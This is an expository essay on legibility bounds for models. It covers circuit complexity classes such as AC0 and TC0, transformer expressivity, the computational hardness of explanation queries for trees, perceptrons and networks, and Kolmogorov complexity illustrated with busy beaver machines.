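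In one of their constructions, the key is a list of numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. An n-bit input selects a₀ and every aᵢ for which bit i is 1. The function multiplies the selected numbers, raises a fixed number g to that product, and outputs the remainder after division by a prime. For example, with prime 23, g = 2 and key numbers 3, 5, 7 and 2, the input 101 selects 3, 5 and 2, whose product is 30. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so 2^30 leaves the same remainder as 2^8 = 256, which is 3. The real version uses numbers far too large for anyone to work backwards from the output.

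If the circuit stores g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on in advance, it can also raise g to a power by multiplying selected numbers. The whole computation then takes two such products, which constant-depth threshold circuits can compute with polynomially many gates.

The secrecy depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that someone who sees g, g^a and g^b can't efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random power of g. A second construction depends on the difficulty of factoring certain products of two large primes. Nobody has proved either assumption, and a large quantum computer would break both. But theorists have reached similar conclusions about TC0 from lattice problems that they think quantum computers can't solve efficiently.

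Any efficient method for predicting such a function on new inputs would also distinguish it from coin tosses. So if either assumption is true, no efficient learner can work for all of TC0, even if it chooses its own examples. Linial and colleagues' result rules out pseudorandom functions of this kind in AC0, so the two classes differ substantially.

The construction also helps explain why theorists have no comparably strong lower bounds for TC0. Naor and Reingold draw on Razborov and Rudich's work on "natural proofs", which included all lower-bound techniques known at the time. If factoring is sufficiently hard, no natural proof can show that a function with polynomial-size circuits lies outside TC0.

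A tight size limit doesn't necessarily exclude pseudorandom functions either. *The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions* gives an upper bound of 2n + o(n) gates and a lower bound of 2n − O(1) on their circuit size when each gate may compute any function of two bits. The o(n) term grows more slowly than n, so a limit of 3n gates would allow pseudorandom functions for large enough n, provided they exist.

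### The size of a small cipher

These results describe how size grows, but a working cipher has a definite size. PRESENT is a block cipher designed for very small chips, such as those in radio tags. A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble fixed-length blocks of data reversibly. Bogdanov, Knudsen and colleagues report in *PRESENT* that the cipher needs 1,570 gate equivalents. One gate equivalent is the chip area of a two-input NAND gate, as Borghoff, Canteaut and colleagues explain in *PRINCE*.

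This figure measures a chip that reuses its hardware. PRESENT takes a 64-bit block and an 80-bit key and runs 31 rounds of nearly the same steps. Each round XORs the block with part of the key, replaces each group of four bits using a 16-entry table, and rearranges the 64 bits. The compact chip has circuitry for one round and memory to hold the results between rounds. A Boolean circuit can't loop, so it needs a separate copy of the circuitry for each round.

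The written-out version contains 527 copies of the table, 496 to process the data and 31 to update the key. A simple selector circuit computes any function of four bits with 13 two-input gates, so a table with four output bits takes at most 52 gates. The 32 key additions use another 2,048 XOR gates. PRESENT therefore fits in fewer than 30,000 gates at a depth below 200, and a careful designer would need fewer. The logic gate network that classified 51% of small photographs correctly has 48,000 gates, so a size limit that allows that network also allows a cipher.

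No one has proved PRESENT secure. The evidence for its security is that known attacks fail. For one standard attack, Bogdanov and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 2^84 pairs of inputs and outputs, but only 2^64 different blocks exist. Trying every key would take 2^80 attempts.

### Learning from behaviour and reading the wiring

A cipher hides its rule from someone who sees only inputs and outputs, but it may not hide it from someone who can see the wiring. In a plainly laid out PRESENT circuit with a built-in key, a reader would find hundreds of copies of the same small table connected in a regular pattern, and could recover the key from where the circuit inverts bits. Naor and Reingold's function likewise contains its key numbers, and anyone who finds them can compute every output.

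Their theorem therefore limits what testing can reveal about a network, but it does not show that the wiring of a TC0 network is unreadable. A reader who inspects the wiring may still fail to find the key, because nothing in training makes a network lay out a rule plainly, and a network could in principle spread the same numbers over many weights.

Parity shows why difficulty for a restricted class of circuits is a poor measure of difficulty for people. AC0 can't compute parity at every length, but a person can describe it easily. Someone who knows that a circuit computes the parity of some subset of 16 bits can find the subset in a few minutes with 17 tests, one on the all-zero input and one on each input with a single 1. Bit i belongs to the subset if turning it on changes the answer.

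Even a rule that is easy to learn and read can be hard to invert. *Cryptography in NC0* (Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz, 2006) studies one-way functions in which each output bit depends on a constant number of input bits. Its main result shows how to convert any one-way function that two-input gates can compute at depth proportional to log n into a one-way function in which each output bit depends on only four input bits.

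Each output bit of the converted function then depends on four input bits, so a table with 16 rows describes it fully. With 1,000 input bits, there are about 41 billion possible sets of four, and a computer could find the right set by checking them all against examples. The function has no secret key, and each part is fully understandable. Yet if suitable one-way functions exist, no efficient method can reliably find an input that produces a given output.

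How hard a function is to invert also depends on how many steps can be done in sequence. *Fine-grained Cryptography* credits Håstad with a function that takes n inputs and outputs x₁, then x₁ XOR x₂, then x₂ XOR x₃, and so on. Each output depends on at most two inputs, but polynomial-size AC0 circuits, whose depth can't grow with n, can't invert the function, because recovering the last input means computing the parity of all the outputs. A person can easily invert it in n steps by working from left to right. From the outputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the first input is 1, the second is 1 XOR 1 = 0, the third is 0 XOR 0 = 0 and the fourth is 0 XOR 1 = 1.

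### Where transformers belong

Transformers process all the positions of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so they are natural candidates for constant-depth classes. Which class they belong to depends mainly on attention, the operation that brings information to each position from others by scoring the positions and combining their contents according to the scores.

In unique hard attention, each position copies from the single position with the highest score, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that such transformers recognise only languages in AC0. A language is a set of strings, and a transformer recognises it by answering yes for exactly those strings. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) explains that the proof works because each position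 needs only O(log n) bits, which have only polynomially many possible values, so AND and OR gates can tabulate them within the size limit. These transformers therefore can't compute parity, or check whether brackets balance, for inputs of every length.

If a transformer instead averages over all positions tied for the highest score, it can count. Suppose all positions have equal scores, and each contributes +1 if it holds a one and −1 if it holds a zero. The average is then positive exactly when ones are in the majority. Hao and colleagues show that transformers with averaging attention recognise majority, which is outside AC0. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) proves that such transformers stay within TC0 if their internal values are floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions.

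Deployed language models typically use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight and gives more to positions with higher scores. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) places transformers with any kind of attention, including softmax, in TC0, as long as their internal values have O(log n) bits for an input of length n. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to higher precision, though by its own account the levels it considers "go far beyond what is practical to compute with".

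*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists position encodings, masking, normalisation and precision among the other model details that change the results. It notes that softmax transformers of bounded depth can compute parity if the numbers that mark positions grow quickly enough. This is consistent with the TC0 results, since TC0 contains parity. All these upper bounds apply to a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Depth can grow if a model writes out intermediate steps, or loops through its layers more often on longer inputs.

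Being in TC0 mainly limits what transformers can compute, and much of that limit is still conjectural. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that transformers can't compute every polynomial-time function if L ≠ P, meaning that some problems solvable in polynomial time need more than logarithmic memory. Most theorists believe this, but no one has proved it. Unconditional results, which don't rely on an unproven assumption, are rarer. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) credits Chen, Peng and Wu with the first for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most chatbots, when precision is allowed to grow. The paper extends their work with a function that any constant-depth transformer needs large width to compute.

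Knowing a network's class gives a reader a formal language for describing it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) recounts that when one fast algorithm generates all the circuits, AC0 is equivalent to first-order logic with a predicate for reading the bits of a number. Formulas in this logic make statements such as "some position holds an a, and every later position holds a b". The logic for TC0 adds "for most positions". For some kinds of hard attention, transformers and logic match exactly. But the equivalence doesn't limit the formula's length, and a formula with a million clauses would be no more readable than the network it describes.

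### A class describes a family, not a network

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a single circuit can't handle strings of every length. AC0 and TC0 therefore classify families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length, and their limits on depth and size apply to the whole family.

Without further conditions, the circuits in a family can be unrelated to each other. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that TC0 in this loose sense contains undecidable problems, which no computer program can solve. For instance, the circuit for length n could ignore its input and always output 1 if the nth computer program eventually stops, and always output 0 otherwise. Each circuit is trivial to read, but no algorithm can produce the whole family. Theorists usually prevent this by requiring uniformity. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*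 (2026) uses a common version, in which a single algorithm with logarithmic memory must be able to construct the circuit for every length.

Even when families must be uniform, AC0 and TC0 don't distinguish one finite network from another. Take the PRESENT circuit, which reads 64 bits of data and 80 bits of key. Define a family that uses this circuit for inputs of length 144 and outputs 0 for every other length. The family's depth and size are bounded by constants, and one algorithm can generate all its circuits, so it is uniform and belongs to AC0. The same construction puts any finite network whose values have a fixed number of bits in some AC0 family, whether the network contains a cipher, a table of coin tosses or a parity function.

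This doesn't contradict the learning result for AC0. The algorithm's running time depends on M and d, and for a circuit as deep as PRESENT's, the lemma gives a t greater than 10^400, although the circuit has only 144 inputs. The algorithm would have to consider every subset of the inputs, so the circuit's membership in AC0 doesn't reduce the running time.

For the same reason, placing transformers in TC0 doesn't distinguish between a model with ten layers and one with a thousand. Both have constant depth, and both keep the same number of weights as the input gets longer. Only bounds with explicit numbers, such as Beame's or the lemma of Linial and colleagues, apply to a single network. These bounds rule out almost nothing for circuits of more than three layers at practical sizes.

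## How hard it is to answer questions about small and shallow models

A legibility bound has to specify the reader's task, and explanation queries are tasks precise enough to prove theorems about. The reader in these theorems is a computer that has the model's complete wiring, unlike the learner for AC0 circuits, which has only examples. The theorems measure the reader's effort as running time and show how it grows with the model's size.

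### Four questions about one decision

Besides the three explanation queries already introduced, Barceló and colleagues study a fourth, which checks a proposed reason for a model's answer. All four apply to models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no answer. For example, a small perceptron for loan decisions might add 3 points for a steady job, 2 for owning a home, 2 for savings and 1 for being an existing customer, and subtract 4 for a past default. It approves the loan if the total is at least 4. An applicant who has a steady job and savings and is an existing customer, but doesn't own a home and has no past default, scores 6 and is approved.

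For this applicant, the minimum change required is a single flip, since a past default would bring the total down to 2.

A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's inputs that settles the answer whatever the other inputs are. The job and the clean record aren't a sufficient reason, because someone with only those would score 3. Checking a sufficient reason means testing one proposed set in this way. The minimum sufficient reason is the smallest set that works. Here it is the job, the clean record and the savings, which together guarantee 5 points.

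If only the job and the clean record are fixed, seven of the eight combinations of the other three inputs lead to approval, so counting completions gives seven.

For a perceptron, sorting the inputs by how strongly each supports the current answer solves two of these problems. Flipping inputs from the top of the list until the answer changes gives the minimum change, and fixing them from the top until the answer is guaranteed gives the minimum sufficient reason. This works because a perceptron adds up the contributions of its inputs.

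Barceló and colleagues compare perceptrons with free binary decision diagrams and multilayer networks. Each node in a free binary decision diagram tests one input and leads to one of two further nodes, depending on the input's value, until the path ends at a yes or a no. No path tests the same input twice. A decision tree is a diagram of this kind whose branches never rejoin. The multilayer networks have ReLU neurons in their hidden layers and a threshold at the output.

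| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" here describes how the running time grows with the model's size. For an NP-complete query, a computer can quickly check evidence for a yes answer, such as a proposed set of flips, but nobody knows an efficient way to find that evidence in every case. For a coNP-complete query, the same is true of evidence for a no answer. Σ₂ᵖ-complete queries are probably harder still. For example, even checking whether a proposed small set of inputs is a sufficient reason for a network's answer is coNP-complete.

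These questions are easy to answer for decision diagrams because a computer can work backwards from the endpoints. To find the minimum change, it assigns 0 to each endpoint that would change the answer and infinity to the others. Each earlier node then gets either the number from the branch the input currently takes or 1 plus the number from the other branch, whichever is smaller. After one pass through the diagram, the number at the starting node is the minimum change. A similar pass counts completions.

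Finding a minimum sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons than for decision diagrams, since it is NP-complete even for a single decision tree. Counting completions is harder for perceptrons, where it is #P-complete, but this result depends on weights with many digits. Suppose a perceptron has 100 inputs and whole-number weights between −10 and 10. As a computer adds the inputs one at a time, the running total can take at most 1,001 different values, so a table of about 100,000 entries is enough to count the yes answers among all 2^100 inputs exactly. Barceló and colleagues prove the general version, and also show that an efficient method can approximate the count for any perceptron. For multilayer networks, counting stays #P-complete even when the weights have few digits and, under standard assumptions, has no efficient approximation of the same kind.

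### A simple network with a hard question

Barceló and colleagues use the vertex cover problem to prove that minimum change is NP-complete for multilayer networks. Suppose a town wants to put cameras at some of its junctions so that every road has a camera at one or both ends. Vertex cover is the problem of deciding whether k cameras are enough.

The corresponding network has one input per junction, which is 1 if the junction has a camera. Barceló and colleagues convert a logical formula into a network by a general method, but a single hidden layer is enough:

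```
for each road between junctions u and v:
    h = max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v)
answer yes if all the h values add up to 0
```

Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its road has no camera and 0 otherwise, so the network outputs yes exactly when the cameras cover every road. With no cameras, it outputs no. The minimum number of inputs that must be flipped to change this to yes is the minimum number of cameras needed to cover every road. A fast general method for finding the minimum change would therefore solve vertex cover quickly.

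The hidden neurons meet a strict component constraint because each one reads only two inputs, both with weights of −1. Vertex cover stays NP-complete even if no junction has more than three roads, so each input needs to feed no more than three neurons. A town with 1,000 junctions and 1,500 roads gives a network with 4,500 connections. A reader could describe what this network does in one sentence, but answering the query may take an impractical amount of computation.

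Checking a sufficient reason is hard at the same depth. Suppose each hidden neuron tests a three-part condition, and the network answers yes only when the input meets all the conditions. Deciding whether it ever answers yes is then 3-SAT. Barceló and colleagues note that all their hardness results for multilayer networks hold at a small, fixed number of layers. A depth limit therefore makes these queries easy only if it rules out hidden layers, which leaves only perceptrons.

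### Six layers and 36 layers

Minimum change is NP-complete for both shallow and deep networks, so this classification can't show whether depth makes the query harder. Barceló and colleagues therefore use parameterised complexity, which treats the number of permitted flips, k, separately from the size of the network.

Trying every set of k flips always works. With 1,000 inputs, there are about 166 million sets of three flips, which a computer can check, and about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten, which it can't. A better method's running time would grow explosively only with k, not with the number of inputs. Vertex cover has such a method, whose running time is proportional to the size of the map times 2^k, which is about 1,000 for ten cameras. The clique problem is to decide whether some k people in a group all know one another, and most theorists believe it has no such method.

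Theorists sort such problems into hierarchies. One of these, W(Maj), is based on circuits made entirely of majority gates. Its basic problem is to decide whether a given circuit outputs 1 on some input with exactly k ones. Level t contains every problem that converts efficiently into the basic problem restricted to constant-depth circuits in which no path passes through more than t gates of large fan-in.

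Barceló and colleagues prove that for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the minimum change query is at least as hard as every problem in level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. The query therefore belongs to level 10 for six-layer networks (t = 1) and is at least as hard as every problem in level 11 for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If level 11 contains problems that level 10 doesn't, then the minimum change query is strictly easier for six-layer networks than for 36-layer ones.

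The theorem assumes that the number of digits in each weight is at most a constant times the number of digits in the neuron count. It also assumes that the levels of the hierarchy are distinct, which no one has proved and which would imply P ≠ NP. Even under these assumptions, the theorem compares networks of L layers only with those of 3L + 18 or more, so it doesn't show that questions about six-layer networks are easier to answer than questions about twelve-layer ones.

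Even for six-layer networks, the minimum change query is at least as hard as every problem in level 1, including the clique problem. The theorem supports the common belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones, but it doesn't give a depth at which the query becomes manageable.

### Limiting the number of trees

Limiting the number of parts can work better. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study ensembles, which combine several smaller models by vote. A random forest, for example, combines decision trees. They vary the type, size and number of the smaller models, and add a fifth query, the Shapley value, a popular measure of how much an input contributed to an answer. It averages the input's effect over every order in which the inputs could become known.

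All five queries stay hard for ensembles of decision trees, linear models or neural networks when only the size of each part is limited, even to a constant. For example, it is coNP-complete to decide whether every possible input meets at least one condition in a list of three-part conditions such as "a and b and not c". This problem can be turned into a question about an ensemble of small trees. Each of the m conditions gets its own tree with at most four leaves, which votes yes if the condition holds, and another m − 1 trees always vote yes. A majority of the 2m − 1 votes is m, so the ensemble answers yes exactly when at least one condition holds. Checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for a yes means checking whether the ensemble always answers yes, so it is at least as hard as the original problem.

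The result changes if the number of trees has a fixed limit. Suppose an ensemble has three trees with 50 leaves each. Every input ends at one leaf in each tree, so there are at most 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 combinations of leaves. If two conditions on the paths to a combination's leaves contradict each other, no input reaches that combination. Otherwise, all the inputs that reach it get the same three votes and the same answer.

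A computer can answer most of the queries by going through the combinations:

- For the minimum change, it looks at combinations with the opposite answer, counts how many of their conditions the current input violates, and takes the smallest count.
- To check a sufficient reason, it looks for a combination that has the opposite answer and is compatible with the fixed inputs.
- To count completions, it adds up the number of inputs in each compatible combination that gets a yes.

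At a million combinations per second, this takes an eighth of a second. Twenty trees of the same size have up to 50^20 combinations, or about 10^34, which would take about 3 × 10^20 years. These figures are upper limits because many combinations may be contradictory. A model with 20 yes/no inputs has at most about a million consistent ones.

The total number of leaves is a poor guide to how hard a model is to query. With 1,000 leaves in total, a single tree has 1,000 cases to check, two trees with 500 leaves each have up to 250,000 combinations, and 20 trees with 50 leaves each have up to 10^34. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when ease of querying matters. But fewer trees may need considerably more leaves to do the same job. Merging three 50-leaf trees into one could take as many as 125,000 leaves.

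A cleverer method probably couldn't avoid this growth altogether. Bassan and colleagues show that checking a sufficient reason for k trees is equivalent to a clique problem. Two leaves that vote for the opposite answer are linked if they are in different trees and the paths to them don't conflict. The set fails as a sufficient reason if leaves from a majority of the trees are all linked to one another. If no method for the clique problem confines the explosive growth to k, then no method for this query does either. The growth can be confined to k only under a further restriction, such as a fixed limit on the number of leaves per tree.

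Limiting the number of voting models is much less useful when the models are linear. Suppose four binary inputs determine which of the numbers 14, 23, 31 and 47 are included in a sum. One linear model votes yes if the sum is below 61, and another votes yes if it is above 61. A tie counts as a yes, so the pair answers no only if the sum is exactly 61, as it is for 14 + 47. In general, finding an input that gets a no means solving the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

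| Query | One tree | A fixed number of trees | Many constant-size trees | Linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | easy | easy | hard | hard from two |
| Minimum change required | easy | easy | hard | hard from two |
| Minimum sufficient reason | hard | hard | harder | hard from five |
| Count completions | easy | easy | hard | hard from one |
| Shapley value | easy | easy | hard | hard from one |

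"Easy" here means solvable in polynomial time. The figures for linear models are the smallest numbers of models for which Bassan and colleagues report hardness. They state in the introduction that two linear models are enough for hardness in every setting, but their proof for the minimum sufficient reason uses five. For trees, finding a minimum sufficient reason is hard even with a single tree. It becomes polynomial for a fixed number of trees if the reader accepts any reason that can't be shortened, rather than the smallest one.

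The result for two linear models also depends on weights with many digits. With 100 inputs and whole-number weights between −10 and 10, the two running totals can form at most about a million pairs of values. A computer can use a table of these pairs to check a sufficient reason, find the minimum change or count completions in about 100 million steps. With k linear models, the table has up to 1,001^k entries per input, so the number of models matters much as it does for trees. Limiting the number of digits therefore helps if the number of models is also limited. Bassan and colleagues show that without a limit on the number of models, counting is #P-hard even with short weights.

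The tree result is the kind of legibility bound this approach is meant to find. For every ensemble of at most k trees with at most m leaves each, a computer can do three specified tasks by examining at most m^k combinations. Both limits are necessary, because an unlimited number of tiny trees can encode a coNP-complete problem and a single tree with unlimited leaves can store an arbitrary table. However, the bound is useful only when k is small, and random forests commonly use a hundred trees or more.

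### Decision diagrams and the price of easy queries

Turning three trees into one larger tree is a simple case of knowledge compilation, which translates a model into a form that can be queried quickly relative to its size. The translation may take a long time, and the new form may be much larger than the original. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002), Darwiche and Marquis compared many such forms by how compact each can be and which queries it makes easy. Barceló and colleagues credit that paper with an efficient method for checking sufficient reasons in free decision diagrams.

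These diagrams handle parity well. To compute the parity of 16 bits, a diagram only has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It needs one node for the first bit and two for each of the others, or 31 nodes. A decision tree can't rejoin its branches, so it needs 65,536 leaves. Given the diagram, a computer can find the minimum change or count completions in a single pass through the 31 nodes.

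Other functions are easy for a small network to compute but need an enormous diagram. Suppose 40 people have to sit in 40 seats. The function has 1,600 yes/no inputs, one for each pairing of a person with a seat, and outputs yes if every person has exactly one seat and every seat has exactly one person. A network with one hidden layer can compute this with 160 hidden neurons. For each person, one neuron measures how far that person's number of seats exceeds one, and another measures how far it falls short of one. Two more neurons do the same for the number of people in each seat, and the output neuron outputs yes if all 160 values are 0. The network has 6,560 connections, and every weight is 1 or −1.

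A free decision diagram for the same function needs at least 137,846,528,820 nodes. The proof follows each valid seating plan through the diagram to the node reached after the 20th "yes, this person has this seat". If two plans reach the same node, the rest of the diagram is the same for both, so it must also accept a plan that starts like the first and continues like the second. This mixed plan is valid only if both plans had seated the same set of 20 people in the same set of 20 seats by that point.

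For any such choice of people and seats, there are 20! ways to seat the first half and 20! ways to seat the second, where 20! is the product of the numbers from 1 to 20. So at most 20! × 20! plans can share a node. There are 40! valid plans, so the diagram needs at least 40!/(20! × 20!) nodes, which is the number above. The argument relies on the rule that no path tests the same input twice. Without that rule, the mixed path might require one input to have two different values.

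With n people and n seats, this lower bound grows almost as fast as 2^n, while the network needs only 4n hidden neurons. A running time polynomial in the size of the diagram is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the diagram can be far larger than the network. A designer who requires every model to be a diagram with at most a million nodes gets fast answers to three of the four queries, but has to give up this function and others like it.

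### One decision or the whole model

A reader may also want to know something about a model as a whole, such as whether it ever uses an applicant's age. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) define global versions of the queries, which cover all possible inputs. A set of features is a global sufficient reason if knowing their values is always enough to determine the model's output.

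A single decision can have many sufficient reasons. If a model takes a majority vote of 21 bits and all of them are 1, any 11 of them determine the answer, which gives 352,716 different reasons of minimum size. Globally, however, every model whose answer can vary has exactly one minimal sufficient reason, which consists of all the inputs that can change the answer in at least one case. For the majority vote, it contains all 21 bits. A computer can find this set by testing each input separately, without searching through combinations.

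Global questions are therefore sometimes easier to answer than local ones. The table compares them, with the local query before each arrow and the global one after it. A redundant input belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. A necessary input belongs to every sufficient reason, so flipping it alone changes the answer. Π₂ᵖ is the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ with yes and no answers swapped.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
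|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial → polynomial | polynomial → coNP-complete | coNP-complete → coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete → polynomial | polynomial → coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete → coNP-complete |
| Redundant input | coNP-complete → polynomial | coNP-complete → coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete → coNP-complete |
| Necessary input | polynomial → polynomial | polynomial → polynomial | polynomial → coNP-complete |

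A computer can find a decision tree's global minimum sufficient reason efficiently by comparing pairs of leaves. A tree with 1,000 leaves has about 500,000 pairs. For a multilayer network, Bassan and colleagues suggest using verification programs, which try to prove that no input makes a network behave in a specified way. The number of calls to such a program grows only in proportion to the number of input features, but a single call can take exponentially long in the worst case.

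Global questions about perceptrons are harder to answer. Suppose a perceptron has five inputs with weights 14, 23, 31, 47 and 1, and outputs yes if the total is at least 62. The last input changes the output only when the others add up to exactly 61, so deciding whether it ever matters means solving the same subset-sum problem as before. This is quick with five inputs, but no efficient method is known for many inputs whose weights have many digits. A bank could explain each decision of a linear model by sorting a list and still struggle to prove that a minor input never affects any decision.

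### Worst cases and human readers

All the hardness results above concern the worst case. They show that no efficient method works for every model in a class unless widely held conjectures are false, but trained models might be much easier than the hardest ones. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case as a limitation of their approach and suggest looking for properties that better predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice. Researchers already answer queries about tree ensembles by translating them into logical formulas and running general-purpose solvers. These queries also reduce to clique problems, so Bassan and colleagues suggest using the effective heuristics that exist for those problems.

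The worst case is still the right standard for a legibility bound, because the bound has to hold for every network within the size and depth limits. A designer who doesn't need such a bound can instead run a solver on the finished model. If the solver finishes, it answers the question for that model, even if the question is hard for the class as a whole. But the solver may not finish, in which case the designer has learned little after paying to train the model.

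The results also describe how computing time grows with model size, so they don't show at what size a query becomes impractical. A model with 20 yes/no inputs has about a million possible combinations of input values, and a computer can go through all of them to answer any of the four queries, however many layers or neurons the model has. Limiting the number of inputs therefore also keeps these queries practical, but it excludes almost any model that processes images or text. Barceló and colleagues use "strictly more interpretable" to compare whole classes of models, so the term doesn't imply that a decision diagram with a million nodes is easier to query than a network with five neurons.

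The queries don't cover everything a reader might want to know. They allow every combination of inputs, so the smallest change that would reverse a decision on a loan application might be one that no real applicant could make. Counting completions gives every combination equal weight, although savings and home ownership tend to go together. A minimum sufficient reason for a decision about a photograph could be a list of several hundred pixels, which would be correct but wouldn't explain much.

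A more basic objection is that a fast algorithm isn't the same as human understanding. A computer can query a decision diagram with a million nodes in a fraction of a second, but no one could read it. Conversely, a rule can be easy to understand but hard to compute with. Anyone can understand a rule that gives each of 40 people their own seat and lets them refuse certain seats, but counting the valid seating plans for arbitrary numbers of people and seats is #P-complete.

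Barceló and colleagues present their results as a test of whether a formal measure of interpretability matches common opinion. By this measure, trees and linear models are easier than neural networks on most of the queries, as common opinion holds, but only experiments with people can show how large a tree or linear model a person can follow. The results also identify some size limits that let a computer answer particular queries efficiently, including a small number of trees with a limited number of leaves, a small number of linear models with short weights, and a decision diagram of limited size. They give no such guarantee for multilayer networks when only depth is limited.

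## Why a short description can still be unreadable

A budget can limit description length instead of the number of gates or layers. A tight enough limit excludes almost every large table of random bits and leaves less to read. But a short description can specify an extremely long computation, and some short descriptions lead to questions that nobody can answer.

### What Kolmogorov complexity leaves out

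The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function or string is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one in 1,000 such strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

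No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a program of a few thousand bits could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a K above a million. But that string's K would then be at most a few thousand, which is a contradiction.

K does not depend on running time. Two programs of equal length count the same even if one stops after ten steps and the other after 10^100. *The Limits of AI Explainability* measures a reader's effort by K, so its measure leaves out the effort of running the program.

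### A 44-bit machine that runs for 47 million steps

Very small Turing machines show how much running time a short description can produce. In a two-symbol machine, each cell of the tape holds a 0 or a 1, and the machine is always in one of a few states. A table specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this five-state machine in 1989:

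| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | write 1, go right, enter C | write 1, go right, enter B |
| C | write 1, go right, enter D | write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 1, go left, enter D |
| E | halt | write 0, go left, enter A |

Each of the ten entries has 21 options: halting, or one of 20 combinations of symbol, direction and next state. There are 21^10 such tables, or about 16.7 trillion, so 44 bits are enough to specify one. On a tape of zeros, this machine runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. A person who took five seconds per step would have to work continuously for about seven and a half years.

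*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that no five-state machine runs longer and then halts, using Coq, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. With redundant tables left out, the proof had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Automatic methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of these 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it starts to repeat itself. The proof that another never halts is almost 7,000 lines long.

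The result means that a reader with a computer can find out whether any machine with at most five states halts on a tape of zeros by running it for 47,176,870 steps. If it is still running after that, it will never halt.

A six-state table takes 56 bits, and the corresponding bound is useless. Blanchard and colleagues report a six-state machine that halts only after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of powers (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos.

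No program can compute, for every n, an upper limit on how long a halting machine with n states can run. If one could, a computer could decide whether any machine halts by running it up to that limit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every machine. A limit on description length therefore implies a limit on the work needed to decide whether a machine halts, but no algorithm can calculate that second limit in general.

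### A simple rule with an open question

Antihydra is another six-state machine, so its table also fits in 56 bits. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* explains that the machine follows a simple arithmetical rule, which contributors worked out soon after noticing it in June 2024. This program halts exactly when the machine does:

```
h = 8, c = 0
repeat:
    if h is even, add 2 to c; if h is odd, subtract 1 from c
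    if c = -1, halt
    add half of h to h, rounding the half down
```

The first values of h are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90. The first three are even and raise c to 6, and then 27 lowers it to 5. The program halts if h has ever taken more than twice as many odd values as even ones.

Nobody has proved whether this happens. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which has been open since the 1930s. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.

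Contributors have simulated 2^38 rounds of Antihydra's rule, by which point c exceeds 2^37. If each later value of h were equally likely to be odd or even, the chance of c ever falling to −1 would be less than one in 10^28,000,000,000. This makes it very plausible that Antihydra runs forever, but it isn't a proof, because the rule determines every value of h. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still lists Antihydra as unsolved, and gives a total of 608 undecided six-state machines as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one.

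In most respects, Antihydra is readable. A reader can explain its rule in a sentence, carry out any round, and use a computer to find the value of c after a million rounds. The only difficulty is a question about what happens over unlimited time.

Whether a machine halts can be even harder to determine when its description is longer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that halts only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, contradicts itself. Its table takes about 17,000 bits, or two kilobytes. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but no one can prove this from those axioms.

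### Limiting running time as well

For a time limit t, the time-bounded description length of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it within t steps. A limit of L bits and t steps sets a definite legibility bound for one task, because a reader can compute an output by reading at most L bits and carrying out at most t steps. The time limit also replaces the open question of whether Antihydra halts with the question of whether it halts within t steps, which anyone can answer by running the machine.

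The two limits work best as separate numbers. Leonid Levin's measure combines them by adding the program's length to the logarithm of its running time. The five-state champion scores about 69, with 44 bits for the table and 25 for the time. Since doubling the running time adds only one to the score, a limit of 100 would let a 44-bit machine run for about 7 × 10^16 steps. That trade-off may be sensible in a theory of search, but it allows far too many steps for a person to follow.

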